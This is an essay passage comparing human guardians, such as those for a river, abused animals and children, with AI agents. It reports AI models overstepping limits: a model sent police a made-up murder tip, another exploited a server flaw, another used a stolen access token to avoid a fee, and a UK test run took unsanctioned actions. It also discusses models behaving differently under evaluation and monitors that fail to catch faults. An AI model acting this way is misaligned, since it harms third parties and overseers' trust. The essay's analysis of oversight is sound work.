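They must act in the river's interests, which are harder to identify than a baby's because a river cannot feel hunger or pain, even when it runs dry. The Act deals with this by listing four values that the guardians must uphold, one of which translates as "I am the River and the River is me". It also defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic well-being. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who owe it care in return for what it has given them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A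 Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that the law does not claim the river is conscious.

This makes the job possible, but it means people with their own stake in the river decided what counts as good for it. If a gravel company would create jobs but damage a spawning ground, both its supporters and its opponents could appeal to the river's well-being.

When the first guardians took up their posts, the Whanganui Chronicle wrote that the office "represents neither the Crown nor iwi", but it has close ties to the iwi. A trust that acts for the Whanganui iwi provides its administrative support, and Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed* lists a leadership role in that trust among the positions of Keria Ponga, a later guardian. A judge might worry about such a tie in a child's guardian, but it is less worrying here because the Act treats the bond between the iwi and the river as part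 of what the guardians are there to protect. The tie could still cause trouble if the trust wanted something bad for the river.

The Act also limits what the guardians can achieve. It does not change existing private property rights or water rights, so a hydroelectric scheme that diverts some of the headwaters kept its water. Officials making decisions about the river under certain other laws, such as planning law, must take its status and values into account, but they keep their discretion.

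The river therefore gets both consideration and representation. Consideration depends on the good judgment of someone who has other goals, such as an official who weighs the river's interests before granting a permit. The guardians represent the river because their job is to press its interests, and they can object if the official weighs them badly.

There seems to be little evidence on whether any of this has helped the river. The Auditor-General audits the office, and the guardians must find ways to report to the iwi, but they don't have to report to the public. When Ponga replaced Dame Tariana Turia, one of the original guardians, the environment minister called Turia's contribution "invaluable", according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*. The minister represents one of the two parties that appoint the guardians, so this praise is weak evidence,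 as was Minnesota judges' approval of their guardians.

A better and fairly cheap test would use the written decisions that affect the river, in which officials must explain how they took account of its status. Researchers could compare these with earlier decisions, and with decisions about similar rivers that have no guardians, to see whether permits became stricter. They could also compare water quality, though it would respond more slowly and to many other things.

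### When the guardian may also be the defendant

The New Zealand law received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, ruled in *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* that the Ganges and the Yamuna were also legal persons. Indian law already treated Hindu deities as legal persons represented by humans, and the judges extended the idea to rivers that many Hindus worship.

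The judges chose three officials as guardians: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and its advocate general (its chief lawyer). They were to act as parents to the rivers.

Uttarakhand asked India's Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. It argued that the rivers flow through several other states, where its officials have no authority. It was also concerned about liability, because a legal person can be sued. If the Ganges flooded and people drowned, their families might demand damages from the chief secretary. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017.

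The objection about other states is strong, since a guardian in Uttarakhand cannot inspect a factory hundreds of miles downstream. The worry about liability was reasonable but easier to fix. Under the New Zealand Act, the guardians are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their role, and the office, which has its own fund, is generally responsible for the river's liabilities. An Indian legislature could have created such a fund, though a court could not easily have done so.

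The state was also a likely defendant, which was a bigger problem and one that no indemnity would solve. State governments in India license factories and share responsibility for treating sewage. If the Ganges had a claim over untreated sewage, the chief secretary would have had to approve a lawsuit against his own government, and the advocate general, who ordinarily defends the state in court, would have had to argue for the river. California made a similar mistake in 1976 when it let the social worker who had brought a child's case serve as the child's guardian.

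Officials have the advantage of staff and budgets, and they can order a factory to stop discharging waste, while an outside guardian can only complain. But these officials had most of those powers before the ruling, and the rivers were badly polluted anyway. The ruling gave them another duty without giving anyone independent the job of enforcing it.

The Crown is a likely defendant in New Zealand as well, because its ministers and agencies make decisions about the river. But it nominates only one of the two guardians and cannot dismiss either of them on its own. The conflict of interest remains, but someone the Crown did not nominate would take part in any discussion the office had about suing the Crown.

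### Advocates for abused animals in Connecticut

Unlike rivers, animals can suffer, and most people think their suffering matters. In 2016 Connecticut passed Desmond's Law, named after a dog whose owner had starved, beaten and strangled him. The owner was allowed into a programme that lets some defendants avoid a criminal record. The law lets judges appoint a volunteer advocate, either a lawyer or a supervised law student, in cases about the welfare or custody of a dog or cat.

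The advocate works much as a CASA volunteer does for a child, but talks to vets and animal control officers instead of relatives and teachers. The judge decides whether to appoint an advocate and can ignore the advice.

The law requires the advocate to represent "the interests of justice", which can differ from the animal's. Desmond was dead before his case reached court, so no sentence could have helped him, though a ban on owning pets might have protected another dog. For an animal that survives, the most important question is usually where it will live, and a longer prison sentence for its owner does not help the animal.

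Supporters of the law pointed out that prosecutors had dropped or judges had dismissed about 80 percent of Connecticut's animal cruelty cases in the preceding years. That figure somewhat overstates how often defendants faced no consequences, because judges also dismiss the charges when a defendant completes a programme like the one Desmond's owner entered.

In June 2017, about eight months after the law took effect, the Associated Press reported that the state had approved eight volunteers and that judges had appointed advocates in only five cases. In one, a dogfighting case, law students argued against admitting the defendant to a programme that could let him avoid a criminal record. The judge admitted him anyway, but barred him from keeping dogs for two years. The students may well have influenced that condition, although the judge could have thought of it without them.

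Five cases are too few to show whether advocates change outcomes. A larger sample would have the same problem as the Texas studies of foster children, because judges probably appoint advocates in the cruellest cases, which would end in harsher sentences even without an advocate.

The legislature also limited the law to dogs and cats, which voters keep at home. A pig has much the same capacity to suffer as a dog, but a Connecticut judge cannot appoint an advocate for a pig under this law.

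### AI developers' rules on third parties

No court appoints anyone to speak for the people and animals that an AI system affects. Their protection depends mostly on rules that developers write for their own models.

In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of its rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The constitution distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude should follow its principals' instructions within limits and treat instructions from anyone else as information. It should still care about other people's well-being. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests.

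OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. By default, text in a web page or email has no authority over the agent that reads it. Under rules added in 2025, agents should look for side effects of their actions, especially ones that are hard to undo, keep those effects small, and tell the user about them.

Both companies ask their agents to consider the interests of third parties, but neither promises to have those interests represented. This is clearly right in a negotiation, where the other side can speak for itself or bring its own agent, and an agent that secretly bargained for both sides would betray its user. It works much less well for someone who doesn't know that an agent's actions affect her. Under OpenAI's rule about side effects, for example, an agent about to cancel a stranger's booking would warn the user, who benefits from the cancellation, rather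 than the stranger.

Consideration can apply to every action an agent takes, which is a large advantage because no human representative could review millions of emails and form submissions before they go out. But the developer writes the rules, trains the model to follow them, checks whether it does and decides when to replace it, and third parties have no part in any of this. It is as if the hydroelectric company had drafted the rules on how to consider the Whanganui and then audited its own compliance.

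### Testing how models weigh animals and strangers

Outsiders can at least test how much consideration models give third parties, as Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues did for animals in *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025). They collected 1,850 questions from Reddit post titles and generated another 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Some questions asked for practical advice, and others asked how much it would be worth paying to prevent harm to an animal. Language models then judged whether each answer was likely to increase or decrease harm to animals, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. The results differed significantly between leading models and between kinds of animal.

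*Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, tested models on 1,003 statements that treated animals worse because of their species. The models reliably recognised such statements but rarely condemned them. When asked to write freely, they often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. When choosing between lives, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference for humans when the researchers described the human and the animal as having equal mental capacities, so they may have been weighing capacities more than species.

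Whether a low score on either test counts as a failure depends partly on moral views. Most people eat meat, and someone who thinks eating pork is fine will not agree that a model fails when it does not condemn pig farming. But a model that copies majority opinion about animals will also copy any prejudices the majority has, and the animals cannot object. The researchers' scoring, like a guardian's view of best interests, may be correct, but it comes from people the represented party did not choose.

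Scoring answers on things that meat-eaters and vegetarians both accept could avoid part of the disagreement. If a cook asks how to kill a crab, describing a quick method is better for the crab than describing a slow one, and the cook can still make the meal. A model that lectures the cook without giving a method might score well for its attitude, but the cook might then boil the crab alive.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, also tested how models weigh people who are absent. The researchers had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a certain number in another. They then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

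Almost everybody would call that a fault, so this test is less open to the objection about values. But the size of the ratio needs careful interpretation. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model prefers saving ten Americans to saving one American only 60 percent of the time, because it barely responds to numbers, and that it also prefers saving one Japanese person to saving one American 60 percent of the time. Under the researchers' method, the two preferences are equally strong, so one Japanese life would be worth ten American ones. The same slight preference between countries would produce a much smaller ratio in a model that gave proper weight to numbers. A ratio of ten to one can therefore reflect a strong national bias, weak sensitivity to numbers, or some of each.

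It is also unclear how well any of these answers predict what an agent does when it is working on a task and nobody has asked it about ethics.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is better evidence about that. It describes things Claude models did to real websites while the company was testing or using the models.

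In one test, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip it submitted. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

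The agent's instructions had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had thought about several obvious dangers, but not that the agent might invent evidence in a murder case. Hardly any human assistant would need a rule against doing that, and the general duty to consider other people is supposed to cover such gaps.

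Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, and it matters for working out how to retrain the model. But the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective reading the tip, the victim's family, or a man on that street who resembled any description the police had.

None of them came to harm, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic says the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", but for the tip, this was because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

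The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and by the police's account told them nine days later, on 7 October. (Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical review.) Telling the police on the day of the discovery would have shortened the 81 days by only about a tenth. Shortening the rest would have required someone or something to read the model's submissions as it made them.

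The police could not have complained sooner, because nothing in the tip in their records showed that a machine had written it, and they had no reason to search their spam for machine-written tips. Anthropic would have been wrong to take their silence as reassurance, just as state officials were wrong to assume that every child had a guardian because nobody had complained.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests of another model led to 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when reviewers found them. If somebody had noticed the first one before August, Anthropic could probably have prevented the other 19.

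In other cases the model got around somebody else's restriction to finish a job. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, while working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this "persistence". An assistant that gives up easily annoys its users, so developers have a commercial reason to train their models to persist, but some of the people harmed are not customers.

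Anthropic's report cannot show how often such things happen, because it covers only the cases the company found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate for one much riskier setting. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public models. In nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. The rate is presumably far lower for ordinary users, who aren't asking for a cyberattack and have the safeguards on.

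After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tools' builders already knew about those cases. A fairer test would use incidents they had not seen.

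Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside the company seems to have been close to discovering the tip. But the company itself found the incidents, judged how serious they were and decided what to reveal. It withheld the names of most of the organisations, for security and at their request, which makes its judgment hard to check. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent third-party verification.

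### Whom a third party could hold responsible

The Philadelphia police had a company to complain to, but people harmed by an AI agent may have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues consider, for example, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died.

They suggest borrowing from the law of the sea. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim if the owner does not appear. Similarly, a court could treat an ownerless agent as a legal person and seize its money or order its software stopped. The ship's kind of personhood is the one that would help a stranger harmed by an agent, because it consists of what the ship owes to others, while the river's consists mainly of what people owe to the river.

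One weakness of the comparison is that a ship is valuable and hard to copy, while an agent may have spent its money by the time a court acts, and another copy of its software may be running elsewhere. A rule like this would do little for the person harmed without a deposit or compulsory insurance. It should also apply only when no owner or developer can be found, because otherwise a company could blame its agent for harm that the company should pay for. Leibo and colleagues all work at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents, although they propose the idea mainly for agents without an identifiable owner.

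They suggest that agents have a registered or cryptographic identity so that others can tell which agent they are dealing with. This would be useful even when the owner is known. If the July tip had carried such an identifier, the police website could have flagged it that night as coming from an AI system, and the police could have contacted Anthropic themselves.

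## Which lessons from human advocates carry over to AI

The Philadelphia police did not choose the AI model that sent them a false tip, and they could not check its work or replace it. Nobody outside Anthropic could do those things for them. With human advocates, an outsider usually does at least one of these jobs.

| Represented party | Who chooses the advocate | What standard guides it | Who checks it | Who can remove it |
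|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in an abuse or custody case | Judge | Usually best interests | Judge, and any parent who dislikes the advice | Judge |
| Future asbestos claimants | Company nominates, judge appoints | Undivided loyalty to their interests | Judge and U.S. Trustee | Sometimes the company before it files; the judge afterwards |
| Unconscious patient with a relative deciding | Patient in advance, or a list in state law | Substituted judgment, then best interests | Doctors, who have little reason to object | Patient while competent; later a court |
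| Unconscious patient with only a preference predictor | Probably the hospital | The patient's likely choice | Hospital | Hospital |
| Whanganui River | Iwi and the Crown together | The river's interests and four values in the Act | Auditor-General | Iwi and the Crown together |
| User of an AI assistant | User picks it, developer shapes it | User's instructions, within the developer's rules | User, who sees little of the work | User can leave; developer can change it |
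| Stranger affected by an AI agent | Nobody, because there is no advocate | Developer's rule to consider other people | Developer | Developer can retrain or withdraw the agent |

A judge chooses, checks and removes a child's guardian, which is a lot of power for one person. But the judge gains nothing from a bad guardian, while a developer may save money or keep customers by overlooking a flaw in its own model.

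### The argument for borrowing from the courts

The case for applying these lessons to AI has four premises:

1. Some people cannot supervise whoever acts for them, so they cannot correct or dismiss a bad advocate.
2. Somebody else therefore has to supervise the advocate.
3. Cheap substitutes for supervision, such as waiting for complaints, have failed in known ways.
4. Many of the people whom AI systems act for or affect cannot supervise those systems either.

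If all four hold, the easier substitutes will probably fail for AI too, and nobody should rely on them to justify deploying an AI advocate.

Unlike an unconscious patient, a user can often supervise an AI advocate, at least a little. For example, travellers who asked for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. But in Anthropic's office market, most people with the weaker agent did not notice that they were getting worse deals. So the argument applies to only some of what users ask for.

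None of the advocates examined so far has proved reliable enough to make supervision a waste of money. Relatives correctly predicted patients' wishes 68 percent of the time, and the best Swiss predictor was barely more accurate than assuming that everyone wants resuscitation.

The best-supported lesson is that complaints, judges' satisfaction and disclosure labels are weak checks on an advocate. Minnesota's guardian programme received few complaints while hundreds of cases lacked a required guardian, and its judges were mostly satisfied with reports whose files had serious gaps. "Sponsored" labels barely changed which books people chose. Each check failed because it relied on someone who could not see the problem or had no reason to act on it, and this cause does not depend on whether the advocate is human.

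However, this shows only that weak checks miss problems, not that stronger checks lead to better decisions. The studies of CASA volunteers could not even establish that an advocate helps. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on complaints or labels, but a much weaker reason to think any particular replacement will work.

### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

People who hire someone to act for them can tie pay to good work, monitor the work, and impose penalties if it goes wrong. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that any of these methods will work as well on AI agents.

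An AI model collects no fee and has no career. Kolt, a law professor, quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could try to train a model to care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to control in human agents. Pay is also a remedy for disloyalty, so it wouldn't help when an AI agent fails because a task is beyond it, as often happens.

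This is a bigger loss for employers than for the people in the table, because incentives never did much to control proxy advocates. A wife deciding about a ventilator is unpaid, and Minnesota's guardians are immune from lawsuits over their work. The threat of losing a hospital contract or paying damages can still change what an AI model does, because the developer cares about money and decides how to train the model. The threat can also improve competence, since a company that has to pay for its model's mistakes has a reason to test the model more. But the threat is weak if nobody is likely to notice the mistakes.

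Kolt thinks AI agents will be hard to monitor. They may work too fast and in too many places for people to follow, and some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are difficult to judge even afterwards. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who think it is nearly contradictory to ask humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

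That objection is strong against watching an agent live but weaker against testing, because an AI system's decisions can be logged and rerun with one fact changed. An average custody guardian in Minnesota would have needed more than 13 years to handle 100 cases. Researchers could give a model 1,000 custody files in a day, then give it the same files with only the accusing parent's sex changed. If the model rated the accusation credible for 40 percent of the fathers and 30 percent of the mothers, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

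Reruns have limits too. Testing an agent that decides whom to interview would require a simulated family and neighbourhood as well as a custody file. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Finally, a developer can update a model overnight, and earlier results may not apply to the new version.

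Penalties are the hardest of the three to transfer. A model has no licence to lose and no reputation to protect. Kolt adds that shutting down an agent may be expensive if a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist. The developer or hospital can still lose a licence, if the law requires one. Withdrawing a model also affects all its cases at once, whereas removing a bad guardian helps only the people assigned to that guardian. But a court might hesitate to withdraw a model for the same reason. A typical full-time guardian in Minnesota had 40 cases, which colleagues could take over with some difficulty. If one model handled every case in the state, nobody could take them over without a trained reserve.

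Kolt still finds some use for the law of agency here. A human agent's duty of loyalty saves the client from listing everything the agent must not do, and he thinks AI agents need an equivalent. For example, the instructions for the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police did not rule out submitting forms. One of his suggestions is to presume that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. But language models write convincing explanations with or without evidence, so a rerun would be a better test of loyalty.

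### One model in many cases, or on both sides of one

If one model replaced all of Minnesota's guardians, it might be at least as accurate on average, but it would repeat its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that guardians wrongly reject 10 percent of valid abuse claims and that a second guardian reviews each rejected claim. If the two guardians' mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of valid claims will be rejected by both. A model reviewing its own rejections would often make the same mistake again, so the figure could stay close to 10 percent. An appeal should therefore go to a person or to a different company's model.

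The same model might also represent both sides. A benefits agency could use it to defend a decision while the claimant uses it to appeal. The law of agency generally forbids a human agent to help the other side in the same transaction. Separate copies of a model have no access to each other's information unless someone connects them, so in this respect they are safer than two lawyers in the same firm.

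Copies of the same model share their training, even when they represent opposing sides. In Microsoft's simulated market, every model had a severe bias towards the first offer it received. If both sides' copies have that bias, the side that makes the first offer gains, and the agency will usually have the experience to exploit this. The developer also has a financial incentive to favour the agency, because an agency with 100,000 cases brings in more money than a claimant with one. A tribunal could check for the problem by rerunning a sample of old cases with another company's model representing the claimant, and seeing whether claimants do better.

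### Copilot in an English family court

Reruns and audits depend on somebody keeping a record. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, heard in Truro in September 2026, the judge had to decide on the care of three children whose parents had badly abused two of them and an older sibling. An independent social worker had written five assessments of the parents and other relatives. English family courts usually give such experts' conclusions considerable weight.

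The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes how the expert used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. She said she had used it in a limited way and not for her professional analysis, and had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. The judge saw no significant issue with using it to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling. But later reports still contained what looks like the software's commentary on its own drafts, including a description of the new version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

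Experts in English family cases must already account for any third party's part in a report. A judge reasoned that this duty could cover AI as well as people. This is a modest example of how a rule written for human helpers can carry over to AI, since the court applied it without waiting for new legislation.

The rule still depends on the expert's honesty and care. The problem came to light because nobody had deleted the commentary. If someone had, the court would have received the same rewritten assessment with no sign that software had shaped it. The rewriting matters because lawyers look for weak points in hesitant or uneven wording, and software can smooth that wording without improving the evidence. The court would need the prompts and earlier drafts to find out what had changed.

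The notes behind a report can have the same fault. The Transparency Project also discusses research by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, on an AI tool that records and transcribes social workers' meetings. Councils do not keep the original audio, and the tool tends to fill in gaps. A social worker who gives evidence months later may not be able to say whether a parent used the words in the transcript.

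### Who checks the checker

Courts can order an expert to produce drafts, but most of what would reveal a flaw in an AI model is inside the company that made it. Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside these companies. Before then, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence for this, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Minnesota's judges could seldom check a guardian's report this way, because they saw it without the interviews behind it.

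Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

In November, METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR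 found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

That may be a good reason for secrecy, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. METR was also free to state its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted evidence, which is much better than undisclosed editing. But a sceptical reader is in a similar position to Fonda Morgan, who received a guardian's conclusions and could not question him about them.

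OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that Transluce's access falls short of Altman's promise. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff can examine a few models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

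Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in those models, long before a release. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

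In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that assessors also need to talk freely to employees and read their internal messages. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must tell the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with something awkward to report would probably hesitate to approach them. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

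METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. This removes the dependence on fees that made people suspicious of asbestos representatives. The more serious problem in those cases was that the company picked the representative, and AI developers still choose their own. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

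Revocation seems the most important point. A bank cannot remove its examiner, and New Zealand's government cannot dismiss the river's guardians on its own. Social ties are harder to avoid in a small field, much as asbestos representatives kept coming from the same few firms. A regulator could appoint evaluators from that field and require its own consent for their removal, which would address revocation while keeping the expertise.

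An independent evaluator would still need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that standards can develop. Researchers who study guardians have a similar difficulty because they disagree about whether adoption is a better result for a child than going home. Auditors can already answer simpler questions, such as whether a model favours a sponsor.

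### AI systems that check other AI systems

There will never be enough human evaluators to review everything agents do. Kolt calls AI monitors promising but potentially perilous, because they have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor and people may become less vigilant once a monitor is in place.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may overlook the agent's mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. It would be sensible to use another company's model as the monitor and regularly insert known mistakes to see whether it reports them. Kolt points out that monitoring only identifies problems, so somebody still has to stop the agent and repair the damage.

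### A benefits appeal for a woman with dementia

Suppose Ruth, who has moderate dementia and no close relatives, loses her disability payments because a government agency decides she can cook and wash without help. She says she wants the money back, but she cannot understand the agency's letter or tell a good appeal from a bad one. An AI system could interview her, collect her medical records and write the appeal.

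The tribunal should choose the AI system, and the agency should have no say, because an opponent gains from a weak advocate. That reasoning is sound, but the benefit of excluding the agency is conjecture, as it was in the asbestos cases. The tribunal should also name a human adviser who is responsible for the appeal and can take it over.

The system should pursue what Ruth says she wants, and rely on what she would have wanted only where she cannot say. In most benefits appeals, both will match her best interests, because she needs the money. The three could conflict if winning required a home inspection that frightens her. Putting her expressed wishes first is a value judgment, which evidence cannot settle. Evidence does support limiting what the system may infer, because leading models often failed to recognise when someone's stated preferences did not determine an answer. The system therefore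 cannot be trusted to know when to ask for help, so the tribunal should list the decisions that always go to the adviser, such as agreeing to an inspection, accepting a partial payment or dropping the appeal.

Before appointing the system, the tribunal should find out who pays its developer and whether the agency is also a customer. Telling Ruth about a conflict would achieve nothing. The tribunal should also run several hundred old appeals through the system twice, once with a hint that whoever pays for it would like fewer successful claims. There is good evidence that this is worth testing, since most models favoured a sponsor's more expensive flight after similar encouragement. The test might not catch a preference that the developer had trained into the model, because it would be present in both runs. Comparing the results with those from another company's model might reveal it.

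The system should keep the audio of its interview with Ruth, every document it read and every draft, and it should separate her words from its own conclusions. This step has the strongest evidence behind it. In Minnesota, many guardians' files had no record of an interview that the guardian had cited, and the Cornwall case shows that readers can learn little from a finished report about who or what wrote it. With a full record, the adviser could also remove one fact, such as a neighbour's statement, and check whether the appeal changes as it should.

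Ruth cannot challenge a weak appeal, and the agency has no reason to. Human advisers should therefore redo a random sample of appeals each month, visiting the clients and forming their own view before seeing the system's draft. If the system mishandles 5 percent of appeals, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The evidence against waiting for complaints is strong. Some evidence also supports hiding the draft at first, because some people dropped their own choice about resuscitation after seeing a program's advice. It is conjecture that the sampling would improve appeals, though it would be surprising if it made no difference.

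The tribunal should be able to remove the system from Ruth's case, and a regulator should be able to withdraw it from every case, but the agency should have neither power. After a withdrawal, deadlines should pause until an adviser takes over, and somebody should search the records of past appeals for the same mistake. These proposals are conjecture. The Whanganui River's guardians have secure terms, but nobody has shown that this helps the river, and no court in these cases reopened a guardian's old files after finding a fault.

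A tribunal could test the whole design in a place where people like Ruth now appeal without help and there are too few advisers. It could assign the AI system and the available advisers by lottery. Experts who do not know which kind of help each client had could then judge how many received the payment they were entitled to. Counting successful appeals alone would favour a system that exaggerated its clients' symptoms.
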